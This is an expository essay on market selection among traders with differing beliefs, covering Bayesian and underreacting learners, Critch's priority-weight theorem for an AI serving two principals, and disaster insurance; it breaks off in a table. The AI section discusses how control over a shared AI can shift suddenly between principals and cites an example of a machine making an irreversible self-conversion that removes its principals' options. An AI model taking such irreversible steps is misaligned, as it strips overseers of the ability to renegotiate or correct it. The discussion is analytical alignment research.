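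Each time the two leaders are level, the next flip puts one of them ahead. That leader had given the outcome a probability of 2/3, while the copier had given it 1/2, so the copier's wealth falls by a quarter relative to the new leader's. The copier then makes the same bets as the leader and never makes up the loss. After this has happened ten times, the copier's wealth relative to the leader's is about 6% of what it was at the start. Yet the copier is infinitely often richer than whichever leader is behind at the time, so comparing the traders two at a time would not reveal that the copier vanishes. Massari concludes that no test that compares traders in pairs can identify everyone who vanishes in a market of three or more. The Bayesian mixture of all the traders' beliefs, by contrast, forecasts better than the copier.

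A trader who copies the market's prices does much better than one who copies its richest trader. Massari studies price-copying in a market where everyone has the same discount factor and the same relative risk aversion γ, and the lead keeps changing among the other traders. With log utility (γ = 1), the price-copier keeps a constant share of the wealth. If γ is above 1, the others, like the dogmatists betting on the urn, save less than someone who thinks the prices are right, so the price-copier eventually takes all the wealth and ends the tie between them. If γ is below 1, they save more, and the price-copier vanishes.

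### Near-ties

Exact ties are too fragile to matter much in themselves. Eve and Finn are tied only if the coin is exactly fair and they are equally patient. Such symmetry is rare outside models, although learning can also keep rivals in contention. But near-ties should be common, and they look like ties for a long time.

Let d be the drift in the log odds between two traders, and let s be the step size, meaning the standard deviation of the change in one round. After T independent rounds, the drift has added up to d · T, while the random part has a typical size of s · √T. The two are equal when

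T = (s/d)².

Well before that time, luck mostly determines who is ahead. If the traders started with equal wealth, the worse one still has about a 16% chance of leading at that time. After four times as long, that chance falls to about 2%.

| Traders | Drift d, in nats | Step size s | (s/d)², in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora and Dan, betting on rain | 0.034 | 0.54 | 250 |
| Ada and Ben, with pump forecasts of 3% and 0.1% | 0.0048 | 0.34 | 5,000 |
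| Q and R, after Q moves from 63% to 62% | 0.0124 | 0.98 | 6,200 |
| Eve and Finn, if the coin lands heads 50.5% of the time | 0.0041 | 0.41 | 10,000 |

Q's small improvement in the curve example guarantees that Q wins in the end, but the third row shows that for the first few thousand rounds the market would look much as it did when all three were tied. Differences in patience can be just as slow to show. If the coin is fair and Finn's discount factor is 0.1% higher than Eve's, Finn is certain to take over, but by the rule this takes about 160,000 rounds. Greater caution wouldn't change these figures when both traders have the same γ, because a higher γ shrinks the drift and the steps in the same proportion.

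The case of equally accurate traders therefore describes what we would see in a market of closely matched traders better than the limit theorem does. For long stretches, one trader holds most of the wealth despite being no better than the rest, so years of leading are weak evidence that a trader will win.

For rare events, counting occurrences is more useful than counting rounds. With errors like Ada's threefold overestimate and Ben's tenfold underestimate, the drift takes around 50 failures to match the noise, more or less regardless of how rare the failures are. That is about 14 years at one failure per hundred days, and more than 1,200 years at one per ten thousand days.

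## Traders who learn, but only among wrong models

Most of the traders so far held fixed beliefs. Traders who learn could improve their forecasts, but they can learn only among the models they consider, and a misspecified trader doesn't consider the true one.

Hana bets on a fair coin. She has two models of it. The chance of heads is 40% in one and 70% in the other. She first gives each model a weight of one half, so her first forecast is the average, 55%. After every flip she updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

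Hana's weights move exactly as the wealth shares of two stubborn log traders would. The 40% model has a relative entropy of 0.020 nats and the 70% model has 0.087, so the log odds shift towards the 40% model by an average of 0.067 a flip. After 100 flips, the weight on the 70% model is typically about 0.1%, and her forecast has fallen from 55%, past the correct 50%, to 40%, where it stays.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian's belief concentrates on whichever available model is closest to the truth in relative entropy, unless two models tie for closest. In the long run, Hana forecasts no better than someone who was certain of 40% all along, and the results about fixed wrong forecasters apply to her too.

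A blend with two thirds of the weight on the 40% model and one third on the 70% model would give the coin's true probability. Hana's weights don't settle there because they are her probabilities that each model is the true one. As the flips accumulate, she becomes sure, correctly, that the 70% model is false.

### Moving only part of the way

Ivan has the same models as Hana but underreacts to evidence. After each flip he works out the weight that Bayes' rule would give a model, and then moves only part of the way there:

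new weight = (1 − α) · old weight + α · Bayesian weight,

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If α were 1, he would be a Bayesian.

Suppose the two models put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%, α is 0.5, and Ivan starts with equal weights, so he forecasts 50%. The coin lands heads. At this point Ivan differs from a Bayesian only in learning more slowly. Bayes' rule would raise the weight on the 60% model to 60%, while Ivan raises it to 55%, which makes his next forecast 51%.

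The difference appears when one model has almost all the weight. Suppose a run of heads has left Ivan nearly certain of the 60% model. Under Bayes' rule, another head would multiply the small weight on the 40% model by 2/3, and a tail would multiply it by 3/2, so one of each would leave it where it was. Ivan's multipliers lie halfway between those numbers and 1, at 5/6 and 5/4. One head and one tail together multiply the neglected weight by 1.04, so it grows by about 2% a flip. For other values of α, the product of the two multipliers is

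1 + α(1 − α)/6,

which is above 1 whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1. Moving part of the way softens the falls more than the rises, in proportional terms. The same thing happens when Ivan is nearly certain of the 40% model, so his beliefs always drift back towards the middle.

A Bayesian with these two models has no such drift. The models tie, and the Bayesian's weights wander as Eve's and Finn's wealth did, so the Bayesian is usually almost sure of one model or the other. With α at 0.5, Ivan's forecast is spread roughly evenly over time between 40% and 60%. His average relative entropy is about a third of either model's, and with α at 0.2 it is about a ninth. He does better than both models because they err in opposite directions, and blending them cancels part of each error.

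With Hana's models, 40% and 70%, the 40% model is closer to the truth, so the evidence moves Ivan towards it. When he is nearly certain of it, a head multiplies his weight on the 70% model by 1 + 0.75α, and a tail multiplies it by 1 − 0.5α. One head and one tail together increase that weight only if α is below 2/3. With a larger α, Ivan ends up at 40% like Hana, but later.

### An underreacting trader against a Bayesian

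*On the survival of agents that under-react to information* (Massari, 2020) puts traders like Hana and Ivan in the same complete market, with equal patience and the same models. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) extends the results. Economists usually treat underreaction as a bias, and many have assumed that Bayesians would drive out people who underreact.

One of the results is a guarantee. The underreacting trader never vanishes against the Bayesian, whatever sequence of events occurs. If both have log utility and start equally rich, the underreacting trader's wealth, as a fraction of the Bayesian's, never falls below

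(smallest starting weight on any model)^(1/α).

With two equally weighted models and an α of 0.2, that floor is 1/32, even if an adversary chooses how the coin lands. With an α of 0.05, the floor is about one in a million, so extreme caution could be very expensive.

Ivan's caution hurts him mainly when one of the models is right. If the true chance of heads is 40%, Hana's weight on the 70% model eventually shrinks by about 17% a flip, while Ivan's, with an α of 0.2, shrinks by less than 1%. Both still learn the truth, and Ivan's total loss is finite.

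Massari's other main result is that the Bayesian vanishes when some blend of the models is closer to the truth than any single one and α is small enough that the blend doesn't collapse to one model. With models of 40% and 70% and an α of 0.2, both conditions hold for every true chance from about 43% to 67%. On the fair coin, Ivan's average relative entropy is roughly 0.0045 nats and Hana's is 0.0204, so she loses a nat to him about every 60 flips. If the true chance were 30%, no blend would be closer than the 40% model, so both traders would settle on that model and coexist.

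Massari has three replies to the objection that Hana could avoid all this by considering every chance between 40% and 70%. First, learning from so many models is slower. If one of the two original models is true, an underreacting trader who considers only those two drives out a Bayesian who considers the whole range. Second, some models, such as a regression and a decision-tree algorithm, can't be combined into a single larger one. Third, a Bayesian is by definition certain that the true model is already among those being considered, and so has no reason to add more.

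The second reply is weak, because Ivan already averages his models' forecasts, and a Bayesian could treat each fixed average as one more model. On the fair coin, a Bayesian with this wider range would win, because that trader's forecast would converge to 50% while Ivan's would keep fluctuating. Massari's result therefore shows an advantage for underreaction only over Bayesian learning from the same short list of models.

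*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies the long-run accuracy of a broader family of rules, including ones that overreact and ones whose strength of reaction changes over time. In Ivan's formula, a trader overreacts when α is above 1. With the 40% and 60% models, the neglected model's weight then shrinks on average, so the trader gets stuck on one model, and chance determines which.

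### When smoothing helps and when it hurts

Ivan benefits because his forecasts stay near a good average. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023) tested how far that advantage extends by comparing four ways of learning in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*. The first trader is a Bayesian, and the second underreacts, with an α of 0.35. The third averages the second's most recent forecasts, which smooths them further. The fourth is a forgetful Bayesian who returns to the original weights every round and updates them on the latest observation alone.

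All four have two models. In one, an event has a 30% chance in every round, and in the other it has an 80% chance. The truth differs from these models in one of two ways. In parametric misspecification, the event has a constant chance, but neither model has the right number. In structural misspecification, the chance depends on whether the event occurred in the previous round, which neither model allows for.

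| True chance after the event occurs | True chance after it doesn't | Result in the simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | The moving-average trader takes over |
| 25% | 25% | The forgetful trader vanishes; the others settle on 30% and coexist |
| 15% | 75% | The moving-average trader takes over |
| 75% | 15% | The forgetful trader takes over |
| 35% | 20% | The forgetful trader vanishes; the others settle on 30% and coexist |

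When the true chance is constant, any movement in a forecast is noise. Relative entropy more than doubles when an error doubles, so the average of several fluctuating forecasts is more accurate than those forecasts are on average. In these simulations, once α was below a threshold like Ivan's 2/3, the underreacting trader also became steadily more accurate as α fell further.

Smoothing is a drawback when the true chance changes. In the fourth row, the event tends to come in runs, and its long-run frequency is 37.5%. The Bayesian settles on 30% and has an average relative entropy of 0.199 nats. Only 0.013 of this comes from getting the long-run frequency wrong. The other 0.186 comes from ignoring the runs, and would remain even for a trader who always forecast the exact long-run frequency.

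The forgetful trader forecasts 66% after the event occurs and 41% after it doesn't. The true chances are 75% and 15%, so the forecasts are poor but move in the right direction. The trader's average relative entropy is 0.107 nats, and it holds nearly all the wealth in under 100 rounds. In the third row, the same habit ruins the trader, because it still forecasts 66% after the event occurs, when the true chance is 15%.

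Each of the four traders vanishes in at least one row. Bottazzi and colleagues did find rules that let a trader survive whatever the truth is, but one of them is to consume what one already has and never bet. Another is to be a Bayesian whose "models" are the other traders' forecasts. If there are three others and the trader starts by weighting them equally, the trader gives any history at least a third of the highest probability any of them gave it. With log utility and equal starting wealth, the trader therefore always has at least a third as much wealth as the richest of them.

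This second rule is demanding because it requires knowing how everyone else forecasts. But a trader who bets probably needs some information of this kind. Survival depends on keeping up with the best rival, and a trader who ignores rivals can't tell which patterns they have noticed.

### Learning from prices

Prices carry some of that information, and anyone can see them. Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, studied traders who partly trust the market. Each trader has a fixed opinion, but bets on a mixture:

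belief = (1 − α) · market consensus + α · own opinion.

If everyone has log utility and total consumption is constant, the consensus is the probability implied by current prices. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, Dindo and Massari (2019), works through an example with a fair coin. The traders, here called Kim and Leo, have opinions of 40% and 70% for the chance of heads, and both have an α of 0.2.

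Suppose Kim has nearly all the wealth, so the price of a heads ticket is close to 0.40. Kim then puts the chance of heads at 40%, while Leo puts it at 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%, or 46%. Leo is closer to the truth and gains wealth on average. If Leo has nearly all the wealth instead, the price is close to 0.70 and Kim's belief is 64%, so Kim gains on average. Neither can take over, and the price hovers around 0.4875, where their beliefs are 47% and 53% and equally accurate.

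Kim's and Leo's wealth shares follow the same equation as Ivan's weights on his two models, so the price always equals Ivan's forecast. Both have an average relative entropy of about 0.0045 nats, less than a quarter of the figure for Kim's opinion alone. Here both traders' errors survive and largely cancel, whereas in the rain market selection eliminated one of two opposite errors and made the price worse.

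Like any balancing of errors, the improvement requires opinions on both sides of the truth. Both traders must also give the price enough weight. If Leo's α is 0.9, he believes 67% even when the price is 0.40, so he vanishes and the price settles at 0.40. If Leo's α is 0.2 but Kim ignores the price, both survive, but the price is no more accurate on average than Kim, whose accuracy never changes. This follows from Dindo and Massari's proof that every surviving trader is as accurate on average as the consensus.

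The more both traders trust the market, the more accurate it becomes. As α falls towards zero for both, the price's average relative entropy also falls to zero, even though neither trader's own opinion is right. Dindo and Massari call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the price adjusts more slowly as the traders' beliefs become more alike. With an α of 0.2, it takes on the order of 60 flips to recover from a disturbance, and with an α of 0.001 it takes more than 10,000. If α were exactly zero for everyone, the price would reflect no opinions and could take any value.

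### Learners without a list of models

Some learning methods don't require the truth to be one of a few given models, or even to lie between them. Computer scientists judge these methods by regret. In a betting market, a trader's regret is how far the log of their wealth falls below the log of the wealth that the best fixed bet, chosen with hindsight, would have produced. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round tends to zero, whatever the outcomes.

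Suppose that after n flips with h heads, Jun forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Jun then makes the same bets as a Bayesian who initially considers every probability of heads from zero to one equally likely. Easley and colleagues point out that a standard no-regret method is also equivalent to this rule.

They show that a trader survives only if their total regret stays within some fixed amount of every rival's. A trader can therefore vanish even if their regret per round tends to zero. Even someone who knows that the coin is fair has an expected regret of about half a nat, because the best bet in hindsight also fits the chance variation in the flips. A Bayesian whose finite list of models includes the truth exceeds that regret by at most a constant. Jun's regret keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of flips, so the Bayesian eventually drives Jun out. Hana's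 regret grows faster, in proportion to the number of flips, so any no-regret learner will drive her out.

| Trader betting on a fair coin | Expected loss after 100 flips, in nats | After 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Hana (Bayesian, models 40% and 70%) | 2.2 | 205 |
| Ivan (same models, α = 0.2) | about 0.4 | about 45 |
| Jun (no list) | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| A Bayesian with models 40%, 50% and 70% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

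The losses are relative to a trader who knows the coin is fair. Ivan does best over 100 flips because his forecast starts near 50% and stays close to it. But his forecast never settles, so he keeps losing at a steady rate, and both Jun and the Bayesian with the right model will eventually drive him out of the market.

A Bayesian without the true model can still lead for a long time if the closest model is nearly right. Easley and colleagues estimate that if that model's probabilities are off by ε, the Bayesian typically keeps half the wealth for a time of order at most 1/ε² against a rival who has the true model, and at most 1/ε³ against a no-regret learner whose regret grows logarithmically. For example, someone who always forecasts 40% for the fair coin can expect to stay ahead of Jun for about 70 flips, and someone who always forecasts 49% for about 21,000.

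In one simulation, the true chance was 70% and the Bayesian's closest model was 80%. Over the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time, but in the second half of a million-round run, the no-regret learner held almost all of it. The comparison was a little unfair to the Bayesian because the no-regret learner's list of models included 70%.

Easley and colleagues also argue that Bayesian learning is fragile to small random errors in balancing new evidence against old. A Bayesian who has the true model but gives new evidence too much weight one round and too little the next will gradually forget old evidence and never settle on the truth, even if the errors average out to zero. Regret then grows in proportion to time. The damage depends on the size of the errors. With errors of 1%, old evidence typically takes about 14,000 observations to lose half its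 influence. By then a rival model that loses 0.02 nats a round is hundreds of nats behind, so the damage over any realistic period would be negligible, though errors of 10% would be more serious.

### Two attempts to combine the methods

Easley and colleagues propose two hybrids. The first is for a world that switches from one of the trader's models to another. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% for 1,000 flips and then drops to 40%. By the time of the drop, a Bayesian with those two models has about 184 nats of evidence for 70% and needs roughly 960 more flips to undo it. The hybrid adds a tiny amount, 1/t² in round t, to every model's weight after each update. This keeps the 40% model's weight at about one in a million or more, so the trader recovers in around 70 flips. If the world never changes, the additions shrink fast enough to keep the trader's total loss from them bounded.

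The second hybrid is meant for traders in Hana's position. The trader bets as a Bayesian while tracking how a no-regret learner would have done, and switches permanently to the learner's strategy once the Bayesian has fallen far enough behind. The threshold has to be high because even a Bayesian with the right model can fall behind for a while through bad luck. If Hana planned a run of a million flips and kept all bets between 30% and 70%, she would switch after about 280,000 flips, when she was about 5,700 nats behind the learner. The rule ensures that her regret per round tends to zero, but in a market with Jun she would have lost practically all her wealth long before the switch.

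## An AI that serves two principals with different beliefs

Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if the principals of a shared AI want a Pareto optimal plan, influence over the AI must move toward the better forecaster. A plan is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it for one principal, by that principal's own beliefs, without making it worse for another by theirs. This shift is less obvious than the shift of wealth in a betting market, because traders choose to bet, while the principals may never think of betting against each other. Critch and Russell later restated the theorem, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) added a small experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

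Critch had in mind two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI or race to build separate ones. In an interview with Filan (2020), he explained that Pareto optimality makes agreement more likely. If a plan misses an improvement that would hurt neither side, it may offer one side less than it could get alone, and the deal then collapses needlessly.

Critch's theorem extends an older one by the economist John Harsanyi to cases where people's beliefs differ. Under Harsanyi's theorem, when people share the same beliefs, a Pareto optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for building AI that serves people's combined preferences, and mentions in a footnote that it requires common beliefs.

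### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Before anyone has seen the cake, Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

An equal split would give them 20 units each. They could instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, so both prefer this plan to the equal split.

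A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. Suppose the robot gives Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r. Once it has seen the cake, it compares three scores:

- 30r for giving Alice everything
- 20 for splitting the cake
- 30(1 − r) for giving Bob everything

None of these scores depends on the colour, so the robot does the same thing whether the cake is red or green, except that it could use the colour to break an exact tie. At r = 2/3, for example, giving Alice everything and splitting the cake both score 20. A robot that chooses between those two options never gives Bob more than half the cake, so his expected utility is at most 20, not 27. At r = 1/3, the same limit applies to Alice.

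The plan works if the robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to the colour the robot sees. Starting from equal weights, a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The three options now score 27, 20 and 3, so Alice gets the cake. Any starting weight for Alice between about 18% and 82% produces the same plan. But the disagreement has to be large enough. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the best all-or-nothing option would score 18, so the robot would split the cake.

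Alice and Bob expect a combined 54 units from the bet, although it yields only 30 and no division of the cake yields more than 40. They both like the bet because each thinks the other will probably lose.

### The priority-weight theorem

Suppose an AI has taken a series of actions a and made a series of observations o. Under a Pareto optimal plan, its next action maximises

w(1) · P1(o|a) · E1[U1] + w(2) · P2(o|a) · E2[U2].

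Here w(1) and w(2) are starting weights, which the principals settle when they negotiate the plan. P1(o|a) is the probability, under principal 1's initial beliefs, of everything the AI has observed, given the actions it took. E1[U1] is principal 1's expected utility from the action after they update their beliefs on those observations. The terms for principal 2 are defined the same way. Each principal's expected utility is multiplied by their priority weight, w · P. If the principals have the same beliefs, P1 and P2 are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. The theorem also holds for more than two principals.

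The proof begins with whole plans instead of single actions. Each possible plan is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility by her beliefs on one axis and Bob's by his on the other. The AI can pick between two plans at random at the start, so every point on the line between them is also available, which makes the set of points convex. The Pareto optimal plans lie on its upper right-hand edge. Through any point on that edge runs a straight line with the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives the two starting weights, and the plan at that point maximises w(1) · E1[U1] + w(2) · E2[U2], calculated before the AI acts.

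Critch then imagines a single coin toss, made before the AI starts, whose result the AI never sees. With probability w(1), the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. With probability w(2), it works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. The AI's expected utility then equals the weighted sum above. A Pareto optimal plan is therefore the best plan for a single decision-maker who does not know how the coin landed.

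By Bayes' rule, such a decision-maker should multiply the probability of "Alice's side" by the probability Alice gave to each observation, and update Bob's side the same way using his probabilities. After all the observations, the probability of Alice's side is proportional to w(1) · P1(o|a), which is her priority weight.

Nobody has to believe in the coin, which Critch calls a fiction. Critch points out that it ties a question of fact to a question of value, since in the fiction either Alice is right about the world and her wishes ought to prevail, or Bob is right and his ought to. Critch also speculates that a person who approximately follows such a mixture of outlooks might experience a shift in the weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

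The theorem does not specify the starting weights. A plan that gives Bob a starting weight of zero ignores him and is still Pareto optimal, but he would be unlikely to agree to it. Critch lists this as the first gap to fill, since a workable deal must also leave both principals better off than they would be without one.

Economists had already found the same rule. In the proof of Blume and Easley's market theorem, each trader's priority weight is a fixed weight times the probability the trader gave to the history so far. Beker and Espino (2007) remarked that Pareto optimal allocations typically depend on history when people's beliefs differ. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, derived the rule for a planner who ranks outcomes for a society. If the planner adds up people's weighted expected utilities and never contradicts earlier judgments, each person's weight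 after an event must be proportional to their starting weight times the probability they gave to that event.

Hayashi also considered a planner who dislikes inequality. That planner's weights depend both on people's forecasts and on what they would have enjoyed if events had turned out differently. The theorem still applies because the planner's preferred plan is Pareto optimal, so an AI following Critch's formula would carry it out for some choice of starting weights.

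### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tried the rule in FrozenLake, a simulated grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west. They added a goal for each principal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes its moves never fail. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20% chance of failing and sending the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

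In the first run, moves never failed. The agent set off toward goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had risen about sixfold, and at frame 9 the agent turned and went to goal 1. In the second run, moves failed 20% of the time, and the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had believed failure was impossible, so their weight fell to zero permanently and the agent went to goal 2.

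A principal who sees that they are losing might want to end the arrangement, so Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing principal would expect at each point. They ran 100 simulations from every position the agent had reached, using that principal's beliefs about how the world works. In the first run, Principal 2 would have remained hopeful until frame 9, when their expected reward dropped sharply. In the second, Principal 1 would have lost hope as soon as the first move failed.

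The experiment shows that the formula can be implemented, but little more. The conference reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* asked for more varied tests and a more significant application. Two doubted that principals could state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work. One of the two also thought that people often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else.

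Larger tests did not follow quickly. Critch told Filan at the end of 2020 that individual researchers had shown interest but no whole group had taken up the work. He also said he did not regard the theorem as a recommendation, because people whose beliefs are mistaken can end up badly off under it. Some recent work on AI with several principals takes a different approach. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating AI agents, assumes that each principal has a separate agent, and no single AI maximises a weighted sum. When the agents disagree, the principals reach an agreement, apply an arbitration policy they chose in advance, or go to an arbiter.

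### When both principals are wrong

In each FrozenLake run, one principal was exactly right about how often moves fail. Suppose instead that moves fail 5% of the time and neither principal believes this. Mia is certain the rate is 2%, and Ned is certain it is 20%. They start with equal weights.

Every successful move multiplies Mia's odds over Ned by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, and every failure divides them by ten. It takes about eleven successes to make up for one failure, and there are nineteen successes per failure on average. Mia's relative entropy from the truth is 0.016 nats per move and Ned's is 0.094, so her log odds rise by an average of 0.078 per move. After 100 moves with the expected five failures, she leads by about 2,360 to 1. Ned leads after 100 moves only if at least nine fail, which has a 6% chance.

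| Actual failure rate | Mia's average gain in log odds per move |
|---|---|
| 2%, as Mia believes | +0.153 |
| 5% | +0.078 |
| 8.1% | 0 |
| 20%, as Ned believes | −0.298 |

Both principals could agree to this plan expecting to end up in charge. Ned expects to gain almost 0.3 nats on Mia with every move.

Mia's control doesn't make the robot's forecasts accurate. Suppose that after 100 moves the robot can take a shortcut to her goal that includes ten moves beside a hole. Any failure there ends the run with nothing. A detour is certain to succeed, but it takes longer, so it is worth only 70% as much to her. By Mia's beliefs, the shortcut has an 82% chance of success, so the robot takes it. The true chance is 60%, so the detour would have been better for her.

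By this point five of the robot's 100 moves have failed, but the robot uses this record only to compare Mia with Ned. When it acts for Mia, it still assumes a failure rate of 2%, because she was certain of that figure. If she had allowed for other rates at the start, the record would also have changed the robot's forecasts for her.

### How the AI differs from a market

In the rain market, Cora's and Dan's opposite errors partly cancelled in the price while both had money. The AI's principals benefit from this only to the extent that they want the same things. If Mia and Ned had the same goal, the two terms in the formula would combine into a single expected utility based on a weighted average of their beliefs, which would be close to the truth with suitable weights. When their goals differ, the robot uses Mia's forecasts to serve Mia and Ned's to serve Ned, so neither principal's error corrects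 the other's.

The time horizon also differs. Blume and Easley describe who survives in the limit, where starting wealth makes no difference. Critch's theorem covers an AI that acts for a fixed number of steps, and the starting weights can matter throughout. If Mia had accepted a starting weight of only 1%, she would need about 59 moves, at the average rate, to catch up with Ned. If the robot made only 30 moves, Ned would have nearly a four in five chance of still having the larger weight at the end.

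A principal's patience matters, as a trader's does. Hayashi found that when people discount the future at different rates, weight also shifts toward the more patient ones.

Control over an AI can also shift much more suddenly than wealth in a market. The market models assume that traders are risk-averse, which leads them to share what there is to consume. An AI can share in the same way in special cases. For example, an AI dividing a resource between principals with log utility would give each a share equal to their share of the priority weight, as in the betting market.

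But the theorem allows utilities of any form, and many decisions offer no compromise. The FrozenLake agent can't head for both goals at once, so it switches goals entirely when one principal's priority weight times expected utility exceeds the other's. The cake robot splits the cake only because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. If half a cake were worth 10 units instead of 20, the robot would always give somebody the whole cake, and when the weights were nearly equal, a tiny change in them could decide who got it.

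### Actions that change the evidence

Cora's and Dan's bets had no effect on the weather, but an AI's actions affect what it observes. The formula partly accounts for this because it evaluates the principals' forecasts given the actions the AI took, so neither principal gains influence by predicting those actions. However, the actions still determine which of the principals' disagreements the AI tests.

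Suppose Mia and Ned disagree about how often moves fail on ice but agree about bare ground. An early run of bad luck on the ice gives Ned more weight, and his goal lies across bare ground. As long as the robot stays off the ice, both principals give every observation the same probability, so their weights stop changing. Ned can then keep control indefinitely, even though Mia is closer to the truth about ice. Traders in a complete market don't face this problem, because evidence keeps arriving regardless of who holds the most wealth.

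The AI may also use resources to collect evidence that is useful only for settling a bet. If the cake came in a closed box, Alice and Bob could each expect 20 units if the robot split it unseen, or 27 if the robot looked first. They would both agree to give up anything less than 7 units each to have the robot check the cake's colour, even though neither of them cares about it.

Some actions are irreversible. TurnTrout (2021), an AI safety researcher who uses that name online, gave an example in a talk that Critch had prompted. A machine makes one tea and one coffee per turn for two principals, one of whom wants only tea and the other only coffee. It can permanently convert itself to make two of one drink per turn and none of the other. Unless the principals have exactly equal weights, the Pareto optimal plan is to convert, which removes options the principals might need if they renegotiated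 later.

TurnTrout's example assumes that the principals have the same beliefs, so their weights never change. If they disagreed and the machine was about to make an observation that would largely settle the disagreement, it would have a reason to wait if their weights were nearly equal, but not if one principal already had a much larger weight.

### Trivial observations

Critch and Russell compare the cake robot to a person who arbitrates a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer determines which bettor the arbitrator pays, but it affects nothing else the two will do. An AI that follows the formula treats every observation as settling a bet between its principals, so Ada could lose control of the pump because of her error about deliveries.

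A complete market would also have tickets for trivial events. Real markets offer relatively few such bets, and traders can ignore them, but an AI's principals can't opt out of forecasting what its sensors record. If the robot's camera takes 100 pictures per move, and Ned predicts each one better than Mia by 0.001 nats, he gains 0.1 nats per move. That outweighs the 0.078 nats he loses through his error about failed moves. Whoever chooses the camera could therefore unintentionally determine who ends up in charge.

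### Beliefs that principals withhold or misstate

Unlike traders, who can revise their strategies at any time, the AI's principals supply their beliefs at the start, and from then on only the AI's observations change those beliefs. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch calls this unrealistic when Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, since she would probably want to give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. In the interview with Filan, he named another major shortcoming, which is that the framework can't represent people changing their minds by thinking, without observing anything new.

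Principals may also lie about what they believe. Critch listed this as an unsolved problem, but one of the conference's reviewers thought the rule discourages lying, because a principal gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. The cake example shows that the reviewer's argument doesn't always hold. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal starting weights and Bob reports honestly, but Alice claims to think red and green are equally likely.

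If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 83%, and she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight falls only to 36%, just enough for the robot to split the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20, or 29 units, compared with 27 if she tells the truth. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an equal split.

Alice gains by lying because an honest report would give her more weight after a red cake than she needs. Lying would be riskier over a long series of observations, because by her own beliefs each false forecast would lower her expected log odds. A small trader in a large market has less to gain from lying this way, because betting against their own beliefs hardly moves the price and makes their bets worse.

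## An insurance market between disaster optimists and pessimists

Every move Mia and Ned's robot made gave them evidence about their disagreement. People who disagree about how often the economy collapses get much less evidence, since they may never live through a collapse. *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Chen, Joslin and Tran, 2010) models a complete market in which two groups disagree about this and bet on it.

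In the simplest version, total consumption grows by about 2.5% in an ordinary year, and a disaster cuts it by 40%. Everyone agrees on both figures. The pessimists believe disasters arrive at a rate of 1.7% a year, or about once in 60 years, and the optimists believe the rate is 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years. Neither group ever changes its mind. Both groups are equally patient and have a relative risk aversion of 4.

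### Thirteen cents for a dollar of cover

With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth (1/0.6)^4, or 7.7, times as much to someone whose consumption has just fallen by 40%. An uninsured pessimist would therefore pay up to 1.7% × 7.7, or about 13 cents, for a one-year contract that pays a dollar if disaster strikes. By the same calculation, an uninsured optimist values the contract at less than one cent, so optimists sell insurance to pessimists.

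Chen and colleagues found that optimists sell pessimists disaster insurance for amounts up to 40% of the optimists' own wealth. If a disaster comes, an optimist's consumption can fall by 70%. When pessimists hold only a small share of total wealth, they speculate by buying so much insurance that their consumption would rise in a disaster.

A small group of optimists has a large effect on prices. Once they own 20% of all wealth, the contract costs about 7 cents instead of 13. Measured by the pessimists' beliefs, the equity premium (the extra return expected from shares over safe lending) is 4.7% if pessimists own everything and 2.7% if optimists own a tenth. In the published version of the paper, Chen, Joslin and Tran (2012) warn against inferring disaster probabilities from asset prices, because the prices disproportionately reflect the beliefs of a few optimists.

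### Many small gains and a rare large loss

The optimists keep the premiums in a quiet year and gain on the pessimists, but they have to pay out in a disaster. The groups' beliefs and risk aversion determine the size of each change. A quiet year raises the ratio of the optimists' consumption to the pessimists' by (1.7% − 0.1%)/4, or 0.4%, while a disaster multiplies it by (0.1/1.7)^(1/4), or about 0.49. The optimists therefore need about 177 quiet years to recover from one disaster. If the pessimists are right, disasters come every 59 years on average, so the optimists lose everything in the long run.

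Chen and colleagues worked out how wealth would be divided after 50 years:

| Disasters in 50 years | Chance if pessimists are right | Chance if optimists are right | Optimists' share, starting from 10% | Optimists' share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | 95.1% | 12.2% | 55.7% |
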